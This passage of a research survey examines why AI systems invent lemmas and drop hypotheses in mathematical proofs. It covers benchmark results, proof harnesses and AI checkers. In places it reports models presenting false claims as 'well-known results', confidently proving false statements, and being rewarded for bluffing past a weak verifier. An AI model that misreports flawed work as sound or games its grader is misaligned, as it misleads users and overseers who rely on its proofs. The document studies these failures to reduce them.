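Some fields also have nearly identical theorems in neighbouring settings. For example, the Φ⁴ equivalence holds in two dimensions but fails in three, and theorems about von Neumann algebras often resemble theorems about groups.

Two of the seven invented lemmas in the June round came from Problem 3, a combinatorics problem about weighted coins. This may be surprising, because a claim about coins or graphs takes a minute to test on a small case, while a claim about a random string or an operator algebra usually can't be tested this way.

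*PACE* (2026) describes an AI agent for proving research results and tests it on optimisation and numerical analysis, partly because theorems in those fields have long statements with interacting conditions. All 51 of its tasks with known proofs come from computational mathematics, so they can't show whether other fields are easier.

### Ten problems in June

The table gives the fields and verdicts in Abouzaid and colleagues, with the failures sorted as in the previous section.

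| Problem and field | Passed | Invented lemma | Dropped hypothesis | Other failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Computability theory | 3 of 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2. Discrete geometry | 3 of 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3. Discrete probability | 1 of 4 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 4. Metric geometry | 0 of 4 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 5. Stochastic PDEs | 1 of 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 6. Lattice theory | 2 of 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 7. Combinatorial topology | 4 of 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
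| 8. Matroids and tropical geometry | 0 of 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 9. Algebraic combinatorics | 3 of 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 10. Von Neumann algebras | 0 of 4 | 1 | 0 | 3 |

Problems 3, 5 and 10 belong to analysis and probability, a group that includes von Neumann algebras because they consist of operators, usually on infinite-dimensional spaces. In this group, 2 of the 12 proofs passed, compared with 15 of 27 in the rest. Invented lemmas and dropped hypotheses account for almost the same share of failures in both, with 4 of 10 in the group and 5 of 12 outside it, so these two faults don't explain the group's higher failure rate.

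If you scattered the nine faults at random over the 39 submissions, at least four would land in the analysis group about 27% of the time. Leaving out Momus, which had technical trouble, widens the gap to 4 faulty submissions of 9 in analysis against 3 of 20 elsewhere, but a gap at least that wide would still arise by chance about one time in nine. These figures overstate the evidence, because several proofs of the same problem aren't independent and most of the systems relied on the same model. The argument about side conditions applies best to dropped hypotheses, and the table contains only two of those, one in stochastic PDEs and one in discrete geometry.

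*Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* contains something closer to a count of invented lemmas by field. It describes a harness called Ansatz, which worked on the same ten problems with GPT-5.6 Sol. In one experiment, the agents approved their own intermediate claims, and a fresh AI checker then reviewed a sample. For six problems, this sample included 12 claims picked at fixed intervals, in addition to the main targets. The checker rejected:

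- four of the 12 in metric geometry and four of the 12 in von Neumann algebras;
- one of the 12 in each of discrete probability, stochastic PDEs and algebraic combinatorics;
- none of the 12 in tropical geometry.

The checker can be wrong, and a rejected claim may contain any kind of error. Still, metric geometry did as badly as von Neumann algebras, while the two probability problems did no worse than algebraic combinatorics. The agents solved neither of the two problems with the most rejections, so rejections may depend more on a problem's difficulty than on its field.

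The full version of Ansatz solved Problems 8 and 10 in September, according to its own AI checker. Each took about 45 minutes, roughly as long as the problem on stochastic PDEs, while Problem 4 took about eight hours. No referees graded these proofs. The human solutions had been public since June, but the agents had no web access. If the proofs are right, two of the three fields without an accepted solution in June were not especially hard for a newer model in a better harness.

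### Ten more in October

First Proof reports that in October each of the ten problems was solved by at least one system, so no field in that batch was beyond all the systems. The fields ranged from geometry and topology to statistics and dynamics. *Continual Graph Memory* discusses seven of the problems under short names. The fields in this table are inferred from those names, and the remaining results follow from the systems' totals.

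| Problem | Likely field | GPT-6 Astra alone | ProofCouncil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rhizomic topology | Topology | Correct | Correct |
| Hyperfield cubes | Algebra or combinatorics | Correct | Correct |
| SNC divisors | Algebraic geometry | Correct | Correct |
| Geodesic boundaries | Geometry | Correct | Not correct |
| Flow entropy | Dynamics | Not correct | Correct |
| Tyurin mirrors | Algebraic geometry | Not correct | Correct |
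| Darcy minimax | Statistics | Not correct | Correct |
| Three others | Various | Correct | Correct |

Two of GPT-6 Astra's three failures, flow entropy and Darcy minimax, are in areas that rely heavily on analysis. But ProofCouncil, which used the same model along with others, solved both and failed only on a geometry problem that GPT-6 Astra solved by itself. Ansatz also used the most tokens on geometry, with about 83 million on geodesic boundaries, which it didn't solve, and 57 million on SNC divisors. It used fewer than 25 million on each of the other problems. The published scores don't show which failures came from invented lemmas or dropped hypotheses.

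### School and undergraduate problems

Guo and colleagues found that, on the easier problems in RFMDataset, models did worse in geometry, number sequences, combinatorics and probability than in algebra and number theory. They list calculus, another of the nine subjects, as neither weak nor strong. Eight of the ten models also did better on undergraduate problems than on junior high school ones, which suggests that advanced theorems with many conditions are not the main difficulty.

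The test design partly explains the result for geometry. Models often use coordinates to turn a geometry problem into algebra, but Guo and colleagues told them not to, and also replaced diagrams with written descriptions. The samples are also small, since 200 problems across nine subjects average only about 22 per subject.

The results also depend on which model judges the proofs. The main judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, passed 32.5% of the proofs by OpenAI's o3, while another model, Doubao 1.6, passed 63.5%. If a judge is stricter about the kind of argument common in one field, models will look weaker in that field. Guo and colleagues also don't break down their error labels by subject, so low accuracy in probability could come from hidden assumptions, bad algebra or unfinished proofs.

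### Lean tests in algebra and analysis

Tests in Lean avoid the problem of unreliable judges, and they seem to show a very large gap between algebra and analysis. *MA-ProofBench* has 100 undergraduate theorems in analysis and 100 at the level of doctoral qualifying exams. *FATE* (Jiang, He and colleagues, 2025) is a similar series for abstract and commutative algebra, with 150 textbook exercises, 100 problems at about graduate level, and 100 at or beyond the level of qualifying exams. The table shows how often three specialised Lean provers found at least one correct proof, in 64 attempts at each algebra problem and 32 at each analysis theorem.

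| Prover | Textbook algebra | Undergraduate analysis | Graduate-level algebra | Doctoral-level analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 (671B) | 62.7% | 9% | 3% | 1% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 (32B) | 48.7% | 6% | 2% | 0% |
| Kimina-Prover (72B) | 36.0% | 4% | 2% | 0% |

The extra attempts in algebra can't explain a gap this large. DeepSeek's prover improved only from about 7% to 9% in undergraduate analysis when attempts rose from 8 to 32. However, different teams chose the problems, and nobody matched their difficulty.

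Most of the difficulty seems to come from Lean itself. Pu and colleagues also had three models write prose proofs of the analysis theorems. GPT-5.5 graded 90 of GLM-5.1's 100 undergraduate proofs and 75 of its 100 doctoral proofs as fully correct. In Lean, GLM-5.1 proved one undergraduate theorem and no doctoral ones, with 32 attempts at each. Jiang and colleagues also found that models' prose reasoning in algebra was much more accurate than their Lean proofs.

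A frequent failure in both tests was "Mathlib hallucination", where a model uses a name that Lean can't find. This resembles inventing a lemma, but in *MA-ProofBench* the category also includes real theorems whose names lack the right prefix. In analysis, models also often confused ordinary real numbers with the separate type that Lean uses for measures, which can be infinite. This error is specific to formal proofs, because prose proofs don't use these types.

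Results also depend on what Mathlib contains. No model solved any of the hardest algebra problems in *FATE*, and 38% of those problems need definitions that Mathlib lacked. Doctoral students and postdocs in algebra, working in prose, solved 21% of the hardest set and 73% of the next-hardest set. *AIProver* (2026), which covers translating research mathematics into Lean, shows another large gap between areas that doesn't involve analysis. Its best system scored 93% in number theory but 46% in a group that includes foundations and complexity.

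The prose scores on *MA-ProofBench* are more relevant to these two faults. They fell between the undergraduate and doctoral levels, from 90 to 75 for GLM-5.1, from 85 to 66 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and from 66 to 42 for Qwen3. Functional analysis and operator theory, where infinite-dimensional spaces are common, make up 19 of the undergraduate problems and 54 of the doctoral ones. The drop fits the argument about infinite dimensions, but the doctoral problems are also harder by design, and Pu and colleagues give no scores by topic. All the prose scores may be too high, since *QEDBench* (2026) found that AI judges mark university-level proofs more generously than human experts do.

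The Lean scores are already out of date as a guide to what AI can do in analysis. The best model in *MA-ProofBench*, GPT-5.5, proved 16% of the undergraduate theorems and 5% of the doctoral ones in eight attempts. Liu reports that by September 2026 OpenAI had released a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations with an added force, along with a Lean certificate of about 230,000 lines.

### Distance from the literature

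Models can also look weak in a field because the chosen problem was unlike anything in print. *最严苛数学能力测试结果出炉* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of Nature's report on the June round, reports that Lauren Williams, one of First Proof's organisers, said it was unclear whether the unsolved problems were harder. She thought they were simply further from the published literature in their direction and methods. Abouzaid and colleagues note that systems did best when a problem resembled known results. Problem 2, for example, closely resembled Schwartz's earlier theorem, and every system might have failed on a different problem in discrete geometry.

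Johannes Schmitt of the ProofCouncil team divided the unsolved problems into those where the AI never found a key idea in the human proof and those where it had the right approach but didn't work out all the details. A model could invent a lemma in either case, and neither kind of failure is specific to analysis.

The amount of training text probably differs between fields too. Guo and colleagues suspect a lack of knowledge in geometry, because models made serious errors when proving two of its most basic results. They recommend training on more data from weak fields, but they didn't test whether this would close the gap.

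First Proof's screening of problems may hide real differences between fields. In a field where models are strong, only unusually hard problems pass the screening, which makes that field look more like fields where they are weak. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) instead samples conjectures at random from recent papers. This avoids hand-picked problems, but conjectures from different fields can still differ in difficulty.

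The low rate of misapplied theorems in the previous section also depends on the choice of fields, because Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues took their theorems mostly from algebra, inequalities and number theory. If the argument about side conditions is right, the rate should be higher in analysis.

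## Why do models make these errors, and what makes them make fewer?

Hard problems give a model more chances to go wrong, but difficulty alone doesn't explain why it invents a lemma instead of stopping. There are four plausible explanations, and each suggests a remedy. Trying the remedy tests the explanation only roughly, because the remedy may fail because the model doesn't follow it, or work for an unrelated reason.

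| Proposed cause | Remedy | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Models copy the habit of stating known facts without proof | Tell them to prove what they use | Measured on three models from 2025, with no consistent gain |
| Training rewards a right answer or a convincing proof | Reward rigorous proofs | Proof scores rise, but the effect on these two faults is unknown |
| Models seldom decline to answer | Reward admissions or penalise wrong proofs | The behaviour is measured, the effect of the remedy isn't |
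| Models recall a theorem's conclusion better than its conditions | Put the full statement in front of the model | Conjecture |

The remedy with the best record is a harness that pairs the author of a proof with an independent critic. This remedy doesn't depend on which explanation of the errors is right.

### Telling models to prove what they use

Mathematicians leave out proofs of facts their readers know, and models learn from what mathematicians write. A model could pick up the phrase "it is well known that" without learning which claims are well known. If that were the whole problem, forbidding the habit should reduce these errors.

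Guo and colleagues tried three prompts on the 200 problems of RFMDataset. The first banned arguments resting on intuition, diagrams or the word "obvious", and required the model to prove from basic knowledge any non-trivial theorem it used. The second had the model write a draft, check the logic of every step and rethink the faulty ones. The third combined the first two.

| Model | Problem only | Prove every theorem | Check every step | Both |
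|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao-1.5-thinking-pro | 24.5% | 28.0% | 24.0% | 29.0% |
| o4-mini | 21.0% | 20.5% | 24.5% | 23.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | 37.0% | 32.5% | 36.0% | 37.5% |

When instructed to prove every theorem, Doubao got seven more proofs right, o4-mini one fewer and DeepSeek nine fewer, a net loss of three in 600. With the combined prompt, the total rose by 15 in 600. With one attempt per problem, differences of this size could easily be chance. Guo and colleagues also give a "best" score for each model, up to 42% for DeepSeek, but it overstates what any single prompt would achieve because they picked the best prompt for each school level after seeing the results.

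The AI judge tended to mark proofs down for citing unfamiliar theorems, so the instruction should have raised the scores of any model that followed it, even if its reasoning didn't improve. But proving everything from basic facts makes a proof longer and adds chances for error. The scores also don't show whether invented lemmas became rarer, because they count only whole proofs.

A newer model, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, had a similar instruction in First Proof's June round, and these two faults still broke half of its proofs. Nobody ran the model without the instruction, so the instruction may still have helped a little.

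Imitation of human proofs also explains the wording of these faults better than it explains where they occur. Human authors mostly skip the easy steps, but First Proof's referees complained that models skipped the hard ones. In RFMDataset, vague arguments made up a larger share of the errors on harder problems.

### Training that rewards rigour

In reinforcement learning, a model writes many attempts at a problem, each attempt is scored, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. In mathematics, the easiest thing to score is whether the final answer is right. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) argue in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that this is a poor way to teach proof, because many theorems have no final answer to compare and a model can reach a right answer by bad reasoning.

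For example, a model might be asked whether Σaₙbₙ converges when Σaₙ converges and bₙ = 1 + 1/n. If it uses the false lemma about series from the first section, it answers "yes". That answer is correct and earns the full reward, so training makes the model more likely to use the lemma again.

Shao and colleagues reward the proof itself, in four steps:

1. Experts score sample proofs. A complete and rigorous proof gets 1, a sound proof with minor errors or omitted details gets 0.5, and a proof with a fatal error or critical gap gets 0.
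2. A model called the verifier learns to predict these scores. If the expert's score is s and the verifier's is v, the verifier earns 1 − |v − s|.
3. This reward has a loophole, because a verifier that gives a bad proof 0 earns full marks even if it complains about an error that isn't there. A second model, the meta-verifier, therefore checks whether the reported errors exist and justify the score, and its mark multiplies the verifier's reward. By the meta-verifier's own marks, the average quality of the reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the scores.
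4. The proof-writing model trains against the verifier. It writes a proof and then an assessment of that proof, including a score.

For a response in the required format, the proof-writing model earns

R = 0.76·s + 0.24·(1 − |s′ − s|)·m,

where s is now the verifier's score for the proof, s′ is the score the model gave itself, and m is a mark between 0 and 1 for the quality of the self-assessment.

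Suppose the proof contains an invented lemma, and assume full marks for quality wherever quality affects the reward. If the verifier catches the lemma, s = 0, and a model that scored its own proof 1 earns nothing, while a model that scored it 0 and described the gap accurately earns 0.24. If the verifier misses the lemma, s = 1, and the first model earns 1 while the second earns 0.76. Let q be the chance that the verifier misses the lemma. Then claiming a score of 1 earns q on average and reporting the gap earns 0.24 + 0.52q, so reporting the gap earns more only if q is below one half.

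The verifier therefore has to improve along with the model it trains. Shao and colleagues retrain it on new proofs that are hard to judge. They collect many independent reports on each proof and use further model calls to check whether the reported errors are real. If enough of the reports giving the lowest score are confirmed, the proof gets that score. If no reported error is confirmed, it gets a score of 1. The remaining proofs go to experts or are discarded. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labels entirely.

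Expert graders found that the finished model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. On problems it couldn't fully solve, it usually identified the real faults in its own proofs, which is much more useful to a reader than a confident invented lemma. But Shao and colleagues don't train a matching model on final answers alone, so the results can't show how much the reward contributed to either outcome.

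Later systems reuse parts of the design. Kong and colleagues train a verifier with a meta-verification reward. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) uses DeepSeek's scheme to train NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra to write proofs, but drops the reward for self-assessment, so an admitted failure and a bluff that the grader catches both get no reward. Training quickly raised the model's scores on 133 competition-style problems, with GPT-5.5 as the judge. Because this compares the same model before and after training, it is better evidence that rewarding rigour improves proofs, but it doesn't count invented lemmas or dropped hypotheses separately.

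The resulting system also shows the weakness of using a model as the grader. It scored 30 out of 42 at the 2026 Olympiad, one point above the gold-medal cutoff. Its internal verifier and a separate panel of models had both estimated about 32. The whole difference came from two problems that the official graders gave one point each. Moshkov and colleagues suspect that the models share a blind spot. If a grader used in training misses certain errors, training will reward proofs that contain them. This could be one source of well-disguised invented lemmas, but nobody has shown this.

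### Answering when there is no answer

If a wrong proof and no proof both earn zero, a model loses nothing by guessing. As you would expect from this, the models tested in *IMProofBench* (Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues, 2025) almost always gave a definite answer, even to the 23 of its 77 research-level problems that contributors describe as open. Yet users strongly prefer no answer to a convincing wrong one.

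The wrong answers usually contained just one false claim or extra assumption that made the problem much easier, often introduced as a "well-known result". Different models sometimes arrived at the same shortcut independently, so getting the same argument from a second model is weaker confirmation than it seems. Schmitt and colleagues found no evidence that the models knowingly presented flawed arguments, though they often couldn't see the models' reasoning.

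*BrokenMath*, a 2025 benchmark by Petrov and colleagues, measures this more directly. They had a model alter problems from that year's advanced competitions into false statements, which experts then refined. A false statement has no valid proof, so any seemingly complete proof of one must contain an error, and you can count the bad proofs without finding the bad steps. GPT-5, the best model they tested, "proved" the false statement 29% of the time. The remedies they tried lowered the rate, but not to zero.

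That figure is for a 2025 model, so it shouldn't be taken as a rate for GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. It also mixes two tendencies, deference to the user and unwillingness to admit not knowing, because a request to prove something implies that it is true. A model that defers to the user on such a request may still say "I don't know" when a question doesn't suggest an answer.

First Proof's negative scores in October didn't lead systems in general to decline problems, since only Siege left any blank. Without a run of the same harness under the old scoring, it is hard to say whether the penalty influenced Siege. A penalty that referees apply afterwards can change what a model writes only if someone builds it into the prompt, the harness or the training.

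### Conclusions without their conditions

Papers that use Abel's test often say just "by Abel's test". In training data, a theorem's name may therefore appear much more often with its conclusion than with its full list of conditions, and models may recall the conclusion better as a result. This is a plausible but unconfirmed explanation for dropped hypotheses.

The closest evidence is Liu's report that Rethlas, in its logs on one matroid problem, confused neighbouring notions such as integral and rational K-theory. The Φ⁴ claim, which is true in two dimensions but false in three, looks like the same kind of mistake. But a model that can state the conditions and doesn't check them would write the same proof. You could separate the two explanations by asking a model to state each theorem in full before applying it. If it states the conditions correctly and then applies the theorem where they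 don't hold, the error isn't caused by faulty recall.

The low rate of misapplied theorems in the Lean-labelled proofs is evidence against a strong version of the idea, at least in the fields those proofs cover.

Some harnesses are designed as if this explanation were true. Rethlas must quote the full statement and source of every outside result it uses. It can search Matlas, a search engine with 8.51 million statements from papers and textbooks, each supplemented with the definitions needed to understand it. *TCSAlgBench* (2026), a benchmark in theoretical computer science, compares the results a proof cites with their original statements before scoring the proof. It also checks for false premises and unsupported citations, using prompts partly adapted from *BrokenMath*.

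The quotation rule caused a citation error in one case that Liu describes. Rethlas had found a correct strategy for an open question about algebraic groups, and needed a theorem from a copyrighted book. Quoting the theorem in full would have reproduced protected text, so the system searched the web and cited a survey instead. The survey states only part of the original theorem and omits the assertion that the proof needed. The theorem was real and the proof was sound, but a reader who followed the citation wouldn't have found the result.

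### A critic that hasn't seen the draft being written

In Rethlas, the author keeps its notes between rounds, so it has a record of dead ends. The referee starts afresh each round and suggests repairs along with its objections. The author's written instructions for testing a claim on simple cases include checking that the example satisfies every assumption.

The Ansatz experiment from the previous section suggests why a fresh referee matters. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* reports that the agents rejected only 3 of their own 831 claims, while the fresh checker rejected 20 of the 206 accepted claims it re-examined. The 206 weren't a random sample, but the gap between 0.4% and 10% is large. One of the seven problems this version had marked as solved lost that status after the re-review.

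Liu compares Rethlas with models working alone on three research problems. On the algebraic groups question, GPT-5.5 Pro produced a wrong proof, while Rethlas with GPT-5.5 found a correct one in 44 minutes. On a conjecture about matroids, GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra didn't finish, but Rethlas found a counterexample in about five hours. On a number theory problem, GPT-6 Astra needed many rounds of human guidance, while Rethlas with a stronger checker needed none. Liu helped build these systems and chose the examples, so the comparison shows that a harness can help but not how often it does.

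A single loop still has to handle one long proof, whereas Danus, a successor to Rethlas, breaks the work into small statements. Several workers propose these statements with proofs, and a fresh verifier judges each one. The software doesn't let workers approve their own claims. Accepted statements are added to a graph that links each one to the facts it depends on. If an accepted statement turns out to be false, revoking it also removes everything built on it.

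On a different matroid problem, GPT-5.5 Pro made no progress, and none of three Rethlas drafts passed the internal check. Danus then solved it in about five days. Its graph had 3,157 accepted facts, and the main theorem depended on 499 of them. With that many facts, even a small verifier error rate matters. If each accepted fact had a 0.1% chance of being false, independently of the others, all 499 would be true about 61% of the time. If the chance were 1%, all 499 would be true less than 1% of the time. Liu lists occasional false acceptances among Danus's limitations.

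Stronger models may need to split a proof into fewer pieces. Pharos, the version for GPT-6 Astra, gives workers one to two hours per fact, up from about ten minutes. Its new proof of a known result in algebraic geometry uses only 4 of the 273 accepted facts. Using fewer facts leaves fewer places for a false lemma to enter, but each fact is harder to check.

### What ProofCouncil adds, and at what price

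*ProofCouncil* (Schmitt, Gehrunger and colleagues, 2026) offers the best comparison between a harness and a model alone, because the same referees graded both without knowing which was which. In the June version, which the paper describes, GPT-5.5 Pro writes the proof and also acts as the critic. The critic remembers earlier drafts, but the harness resets it every three rounds. If a critic that remembers earlier drafts accepts a proof, the harness also requires a new critic's approval.

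The extra check by fresh critics mattered on Problem 10. The critic with a memory accepted the draft in seven rounds, but the fresh critics rejected it each time, and the referees later agreed that the proof was incomplete. The author can also consult other companies' models or ask a separate agent to run calculations. In several cases that agent found counterexamples to intermediate claims. Such counterexamples can expose a false invented lemma before the proof reaches the reader.

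First Proof published the costs of both rounds.

| Round | System | Correct | Total cost | Cost per correct proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June | ProofCouncil | 6 of 9 | $3,200 | $533 |
| June | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro alone | 5 of 10 | $117 | $23 |
| October | ProofCouncil | 9 of 10 | $1,888 | $210 |
| October | GPT-6 Astra alone | 7 of 10 | $36 | $5 |

In October, the harness cost about 52 times as much as the model alone and solved two more problems, or roughly $926 for each extra solution. That is cheap compared with a mathematician's time, but expensive for someone who wants to try a hundred ideas. First Proof warns that access to computing could become a barrier to basic research. The new model alone also produced seven correct proofs, compared with six from the June harness, for about 1% of the price. The two were tested on different problems, so the comparison isn't clean, but waiting for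 a better model may sometimes be the cheapest remedy.

The two October systems differ in their models as well as their harness. First Proof lists GPT-6 Astra among ProofCouncil's components, along with GPT-6 Astra Pro, two Claude models and a Gemini model. A fairer test would spend the same $1,888 on GPT-6 Astra alone, which would buy about 52 attempts at each problem. Somebody would then have to pick the correct proofs out of more than 500, and that selection is a large part of what the critic does. More calls also don't guarantee an improvement, as MerLean's lower score shows.

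### Errors that survive the repairs

In June, one of ProofCouncil's critics accepted the invented lemma about valuated matroids in its proof of Problem 8. Schmitt and colleagues later gave the proof to GPT-5.5 Pro again. The model partly identified the weak point but recommended only minor revisions. After reading the human solution, it identified the missing part as substantial, but it fully agreed that the claim was unsupported only after reading the referees' reports. A critic working on an open problem has no human solution or referees' reports to read.

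The critic can also reject good proofs. It rejected every draft of ProofCouncil's solution to Problem 3, which the referees found correct apart from minor revisions. A rule that withheld every proof the critic hadn't approved would have withheld this one. When the critic does find a real gap, the author often keeps patching the same spot without getting closer to a proof.

Still, when the harness fails, it seems to mislead less often than a model working alone. Schmitt and colleagues also tried it on 30 open problems from researchers and received reviews of 21 outputs. Five were complete solutions, two looked promising, eight contained useful partial progress, and four had no errors but made no progress. Reviewers found no false proofs among the outputs that claimed to solve the stated problem. The test wasn't clean, because the team adjusted the harness in response to earlier reviews and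 some outputs still have no verdict.

The remaining two outputs were correct proofs of easier problems than the researchers had asked about. The critic is unlikely to catch this kind of mistake because it interprets the question the same way as the author. Catching it currently takes an expert who knows the question's intended meaning.

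## Can AI checkers find these errors?

AI checkers find many of these errors, including some that human experts have missed, but a proof that passes can still be wrong. A checker built on GPT-5.5 found about two thirds of the known errors in one run on proofs that First Proof's referees had graded. Most tests count errors of every kind together, so the detection rates for invented lemmas and dropped hypotheses alone could be higher or lower.

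Recall is the share of real errors that a checker finds, and precision is the share of its objections that are right. Both matter, because a checker that objects to every step has perfect recall but doesn't help anyone tell which steps are wrong.

### Searching for phrases such as "well known"

In the simplest method, from Banerjee and Bhattacharjee, a program scans a proof for phrases such as "well known", "fundamental result", "clearly" and "follows immediately". It passes each matching sentence, with 300 characters of surrounding text, to a small Gemini model. The model decides whether the sentence makes a nontrivial claim that the proof depends on, with no proof or citation nearby.

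A test of this method used eight proofs that Gemini 2.5 Flash had written for three First Proof questions. One reader had already checked the proofs by hand and found at least one unsupported premise in each. The scan matched six sentences. The checking model crashed on one and confirmed the other five, agreeing with the reader each time. Those five sentences came from only four of the proofs, so the method missed the unsupported premises in the other four.

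All four faults it missed were implicit. One was the misused integral formula from Question 2. Two other proofs applied results about one kind of algebraic structure to a more general kind without comment. The fourth proof expanded powers of a random field by the ordinary rules of algebra, which don't hold for that field in three dimensions.

Eight proofs are too few to give reliable rates. All five flags were correct, but the true precision could plausibly be as low as about 50%. The method caught four of the eight faulty proofs, so its true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 16% to 84%. The study included no sound proofs, so it can't show how often the method would flag one. Gemini 2.5 Flash is also an old and fairly weak model. If stronger models make mostly implicit faults, as Banerjee and Bhattacharjee suspect, a phrase search will catch fewer of those faults.

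Checking the references wouldn't have helped much, because the eight proofs failed where they made claims without citations or applied real theorems in the wrong setting. A second program extracted 22 citations from the proofs and matched 16 to papers online. Its matching was loose, and it paired one real work with a paper on gravitational waves because the two shared an author's surname. Nobody confirmed that any of the citations were fabricated.

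### Checkers that label every step

A more thorough checker reads the whole proof and judges each step. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues trained small models to do this from the prose alone, using the proofs that Claude had written in both prose and Lean. They labeled the steps before the first Lean failure as correct, and the failing step and everything after it as incorrect.

In training, the checker earns up to 0.3 for the right verdict on the whole proof and up to 0.7 for its step labels. If the proof contains an error, the second part is

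0.7 × (share of correct steps labelled correct) × (share of incorrect steps labelled incorrect).

In the six-step proof from an earlier section, which assumed yxy⁻¹ = x at step 5, steps 5 and 6 count as incorrect. A checker that objects only to step 6 labels all of the correct steps correctly but only half of the incorrect ones, so it scores 0.7 × 1 × ½ + 0.3 = 0.65. Because the two shares are multiplied, a checker that calls every step correct, or every step incorrect, gets zero for the labels.

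The table compares the trained checker with commercial models given only instructions. LeanPRM-Bench has 200 proofs from the same source as the training data, half of them incorrect, and a checker gets credit for a proof only if it labels every step correctly. Hard2Verify has 200 competition solutions by three 2025 models, with steps labeled by human experts. Its score is the average of the checker's accuracy on correct solutions and its accuracy on incorrect ones.

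| Checker | LeanPRM-Bench | Hard2Verify |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 80.3% | 81.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 78.3% | 86.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 75.3% | 85.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on Lean's labels | 74.7% | 72.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 48.2% | 37.1% |

Training helped the small model a lot on both tests, but the model matches the commercial ones only on LeanPRM-Bench, where it has learned the test builders' labelling habits. Both tests provide little evidence about dropped hypotheses in particular. With the "theorem misapplication" class removed, LeanPRM-Bench contains hardly any labelled cases of a named theorem used outside its conditions.

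The remaining labels are also noisy. Claude Opus 5 audited 30 flagged steps from each of the two largest remaining classes and found 13 sound in each. If the same rate holds for the 100 incorrect proofs in LeanPRM-Bench, about 43 of them are mislabeled, and a perfect checker would score about 78%. Because the sample is small, that score could be anywhere from about 68% to 87%. The commercial models all score within that range, so LeanPRM-Bench may not be able to distinguish a good checker from a perfect one.

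Human labels contain errors too. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) rechecked Hard2Verify in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* and found that 5 of the 42 solutions marked as correct were wrong, which a human expert confirmed. One relied on a theorem that doesn't exist. Another invented a false lemma that if a rectangle is divided into smaller rectangles, no three of which share a corner, every cut must run all the way across. A counterexample is a square cut in half horizontally, with only the lower half then cut vertically. The vertical cut stops at the horizontal one, where only the two lower rectangles have a corner.

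The original annotators, who had doctoral-level training, had accepted both solutions. A perfect checker would score about 94% against their labels, because its rejections of those five would count as errors.

### The 26 proofs that all four models got wrong

In one run of each of the four commercial models, all of them mislabelled the same 26 of the 200 proofs in LeanPRM-Bench. If the models made mistakes independently at their average rates, you would expect fewer than one shared mistake. Some of the overlap must come from proofs that are hard for every model, and some from wrong labels in the benchmark.

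One of the 26 is a proof that any 1985 different natural numbers with no prime factor above 25 include four whose product is a fourth power. There are nine primes below 26, so there are 2⁹ = 512 possible patterns of odd and even exponents. Step 5 is the claim that as long as more than 512 numbers remain, two of them have the same pattern and their product is a square. Removing that pair and repeating gives at least (n − 512)/2 pairs from n numbers. Step 6 replaces the pairs with the set of square roots of their products and applies the same lower bound to the size of that set.

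Lean rejected step 5, so the benchmark labels it as the first error. Sonnet 5 and Fable 5.1 accepted every step, while Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol first objected at step 6. Step 5 looks sound in prose, but step 6 has a gap because the products of different pairs can have the same square root. For example, 2 × 18 and 4 × 9 both equal 6². The gap is easy to fill, since two such pairs give four numbers whose product is a fourth power, here 6⁴, as the theorem requires. So Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol seem to have been right, though the benchmark marked them wrong.

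The models look worse in another of the 26, where the proof is supposed to find two numbers at which a sum of quadratics is zero. The proof stops after 19 steps, right after naming a sum, and never finds either number. All four commercial models accepted every step.

### Splitting a proof into blocks

A reader of a long proof can easily forget exactly what an earlier lemma said. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) describes a method meant to prevent this. A model rewrites the proof as a set of short blocks, each stating its premises, conclusion and proof in ordinary prose. The model then checks the blocks one at a time. When a block uses an earlier result, the checker takes that result as true but must confirm that its premises hold at that point, a check that a dropped hypothesis fails. The last step is to decide which objections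 are serious enough to report.

In one competition solution, an early result was that a set S can't contain both d and −d. A later lemma relied on this result as if it meant that all nonzero elements of S had the same sign. The set {1, −2} satisfies the first statement but not the second. The checker caught the difference when the two statements were side by side in one block.

The most relevant test uses First Proof's June round. Barkallah and colleagues left out one of the four systems because its proofs contained so many errors, and kept only proofs on which all the referees agreed. That left 13 flawed proofs and 3 good ones, with 24 errors taken from the referees' reports. Mohammed Abouzaid, one of First Proof's organisers, co-wrote the study.

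| Method, one run with GPT-5.5 | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Read the whole proof | 54% | 76% |
| Split into blocks | 66% | 77% |

Both methods could search the web and were told to look up definitions, check that the proof used each cited result correctly, and look for counterexamples. The difference in recall is about three errors out of 24, so the advantage of blocks is plausible but not certain. The test may also overstate how well both methods work, since errors the referees disagreed about are probably harder to spot.

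GPT-5.4 mini, a smaller model, did worse on errors in papers written by people. Barkallah and colleagues collected 100 papers whose authors had later corrected a specific mistake. After eight runs each, the model still missed roughly 40% of the known errors with either method.

Rewriting a proof is also risky because the model may add a missing condition without flagging it, and the checker would then approve a proof that the author didn't write. To reduce this risk, the system can compare the rewritten version with the original and fix any differences, but a model also does that comparison and may miss some.

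### Proposing errors, then testing each one

Checkers also raise false alarms, and a checker that rejects good proofs can throw away a discovery. OSVerify, the system that Nie and colleagues built, therefore separates the search for errors from the decision about them:

1. One model splits the proof into parts, then splits those parts again. It looks for errors in the whole proof and in each part, with the full text always available.
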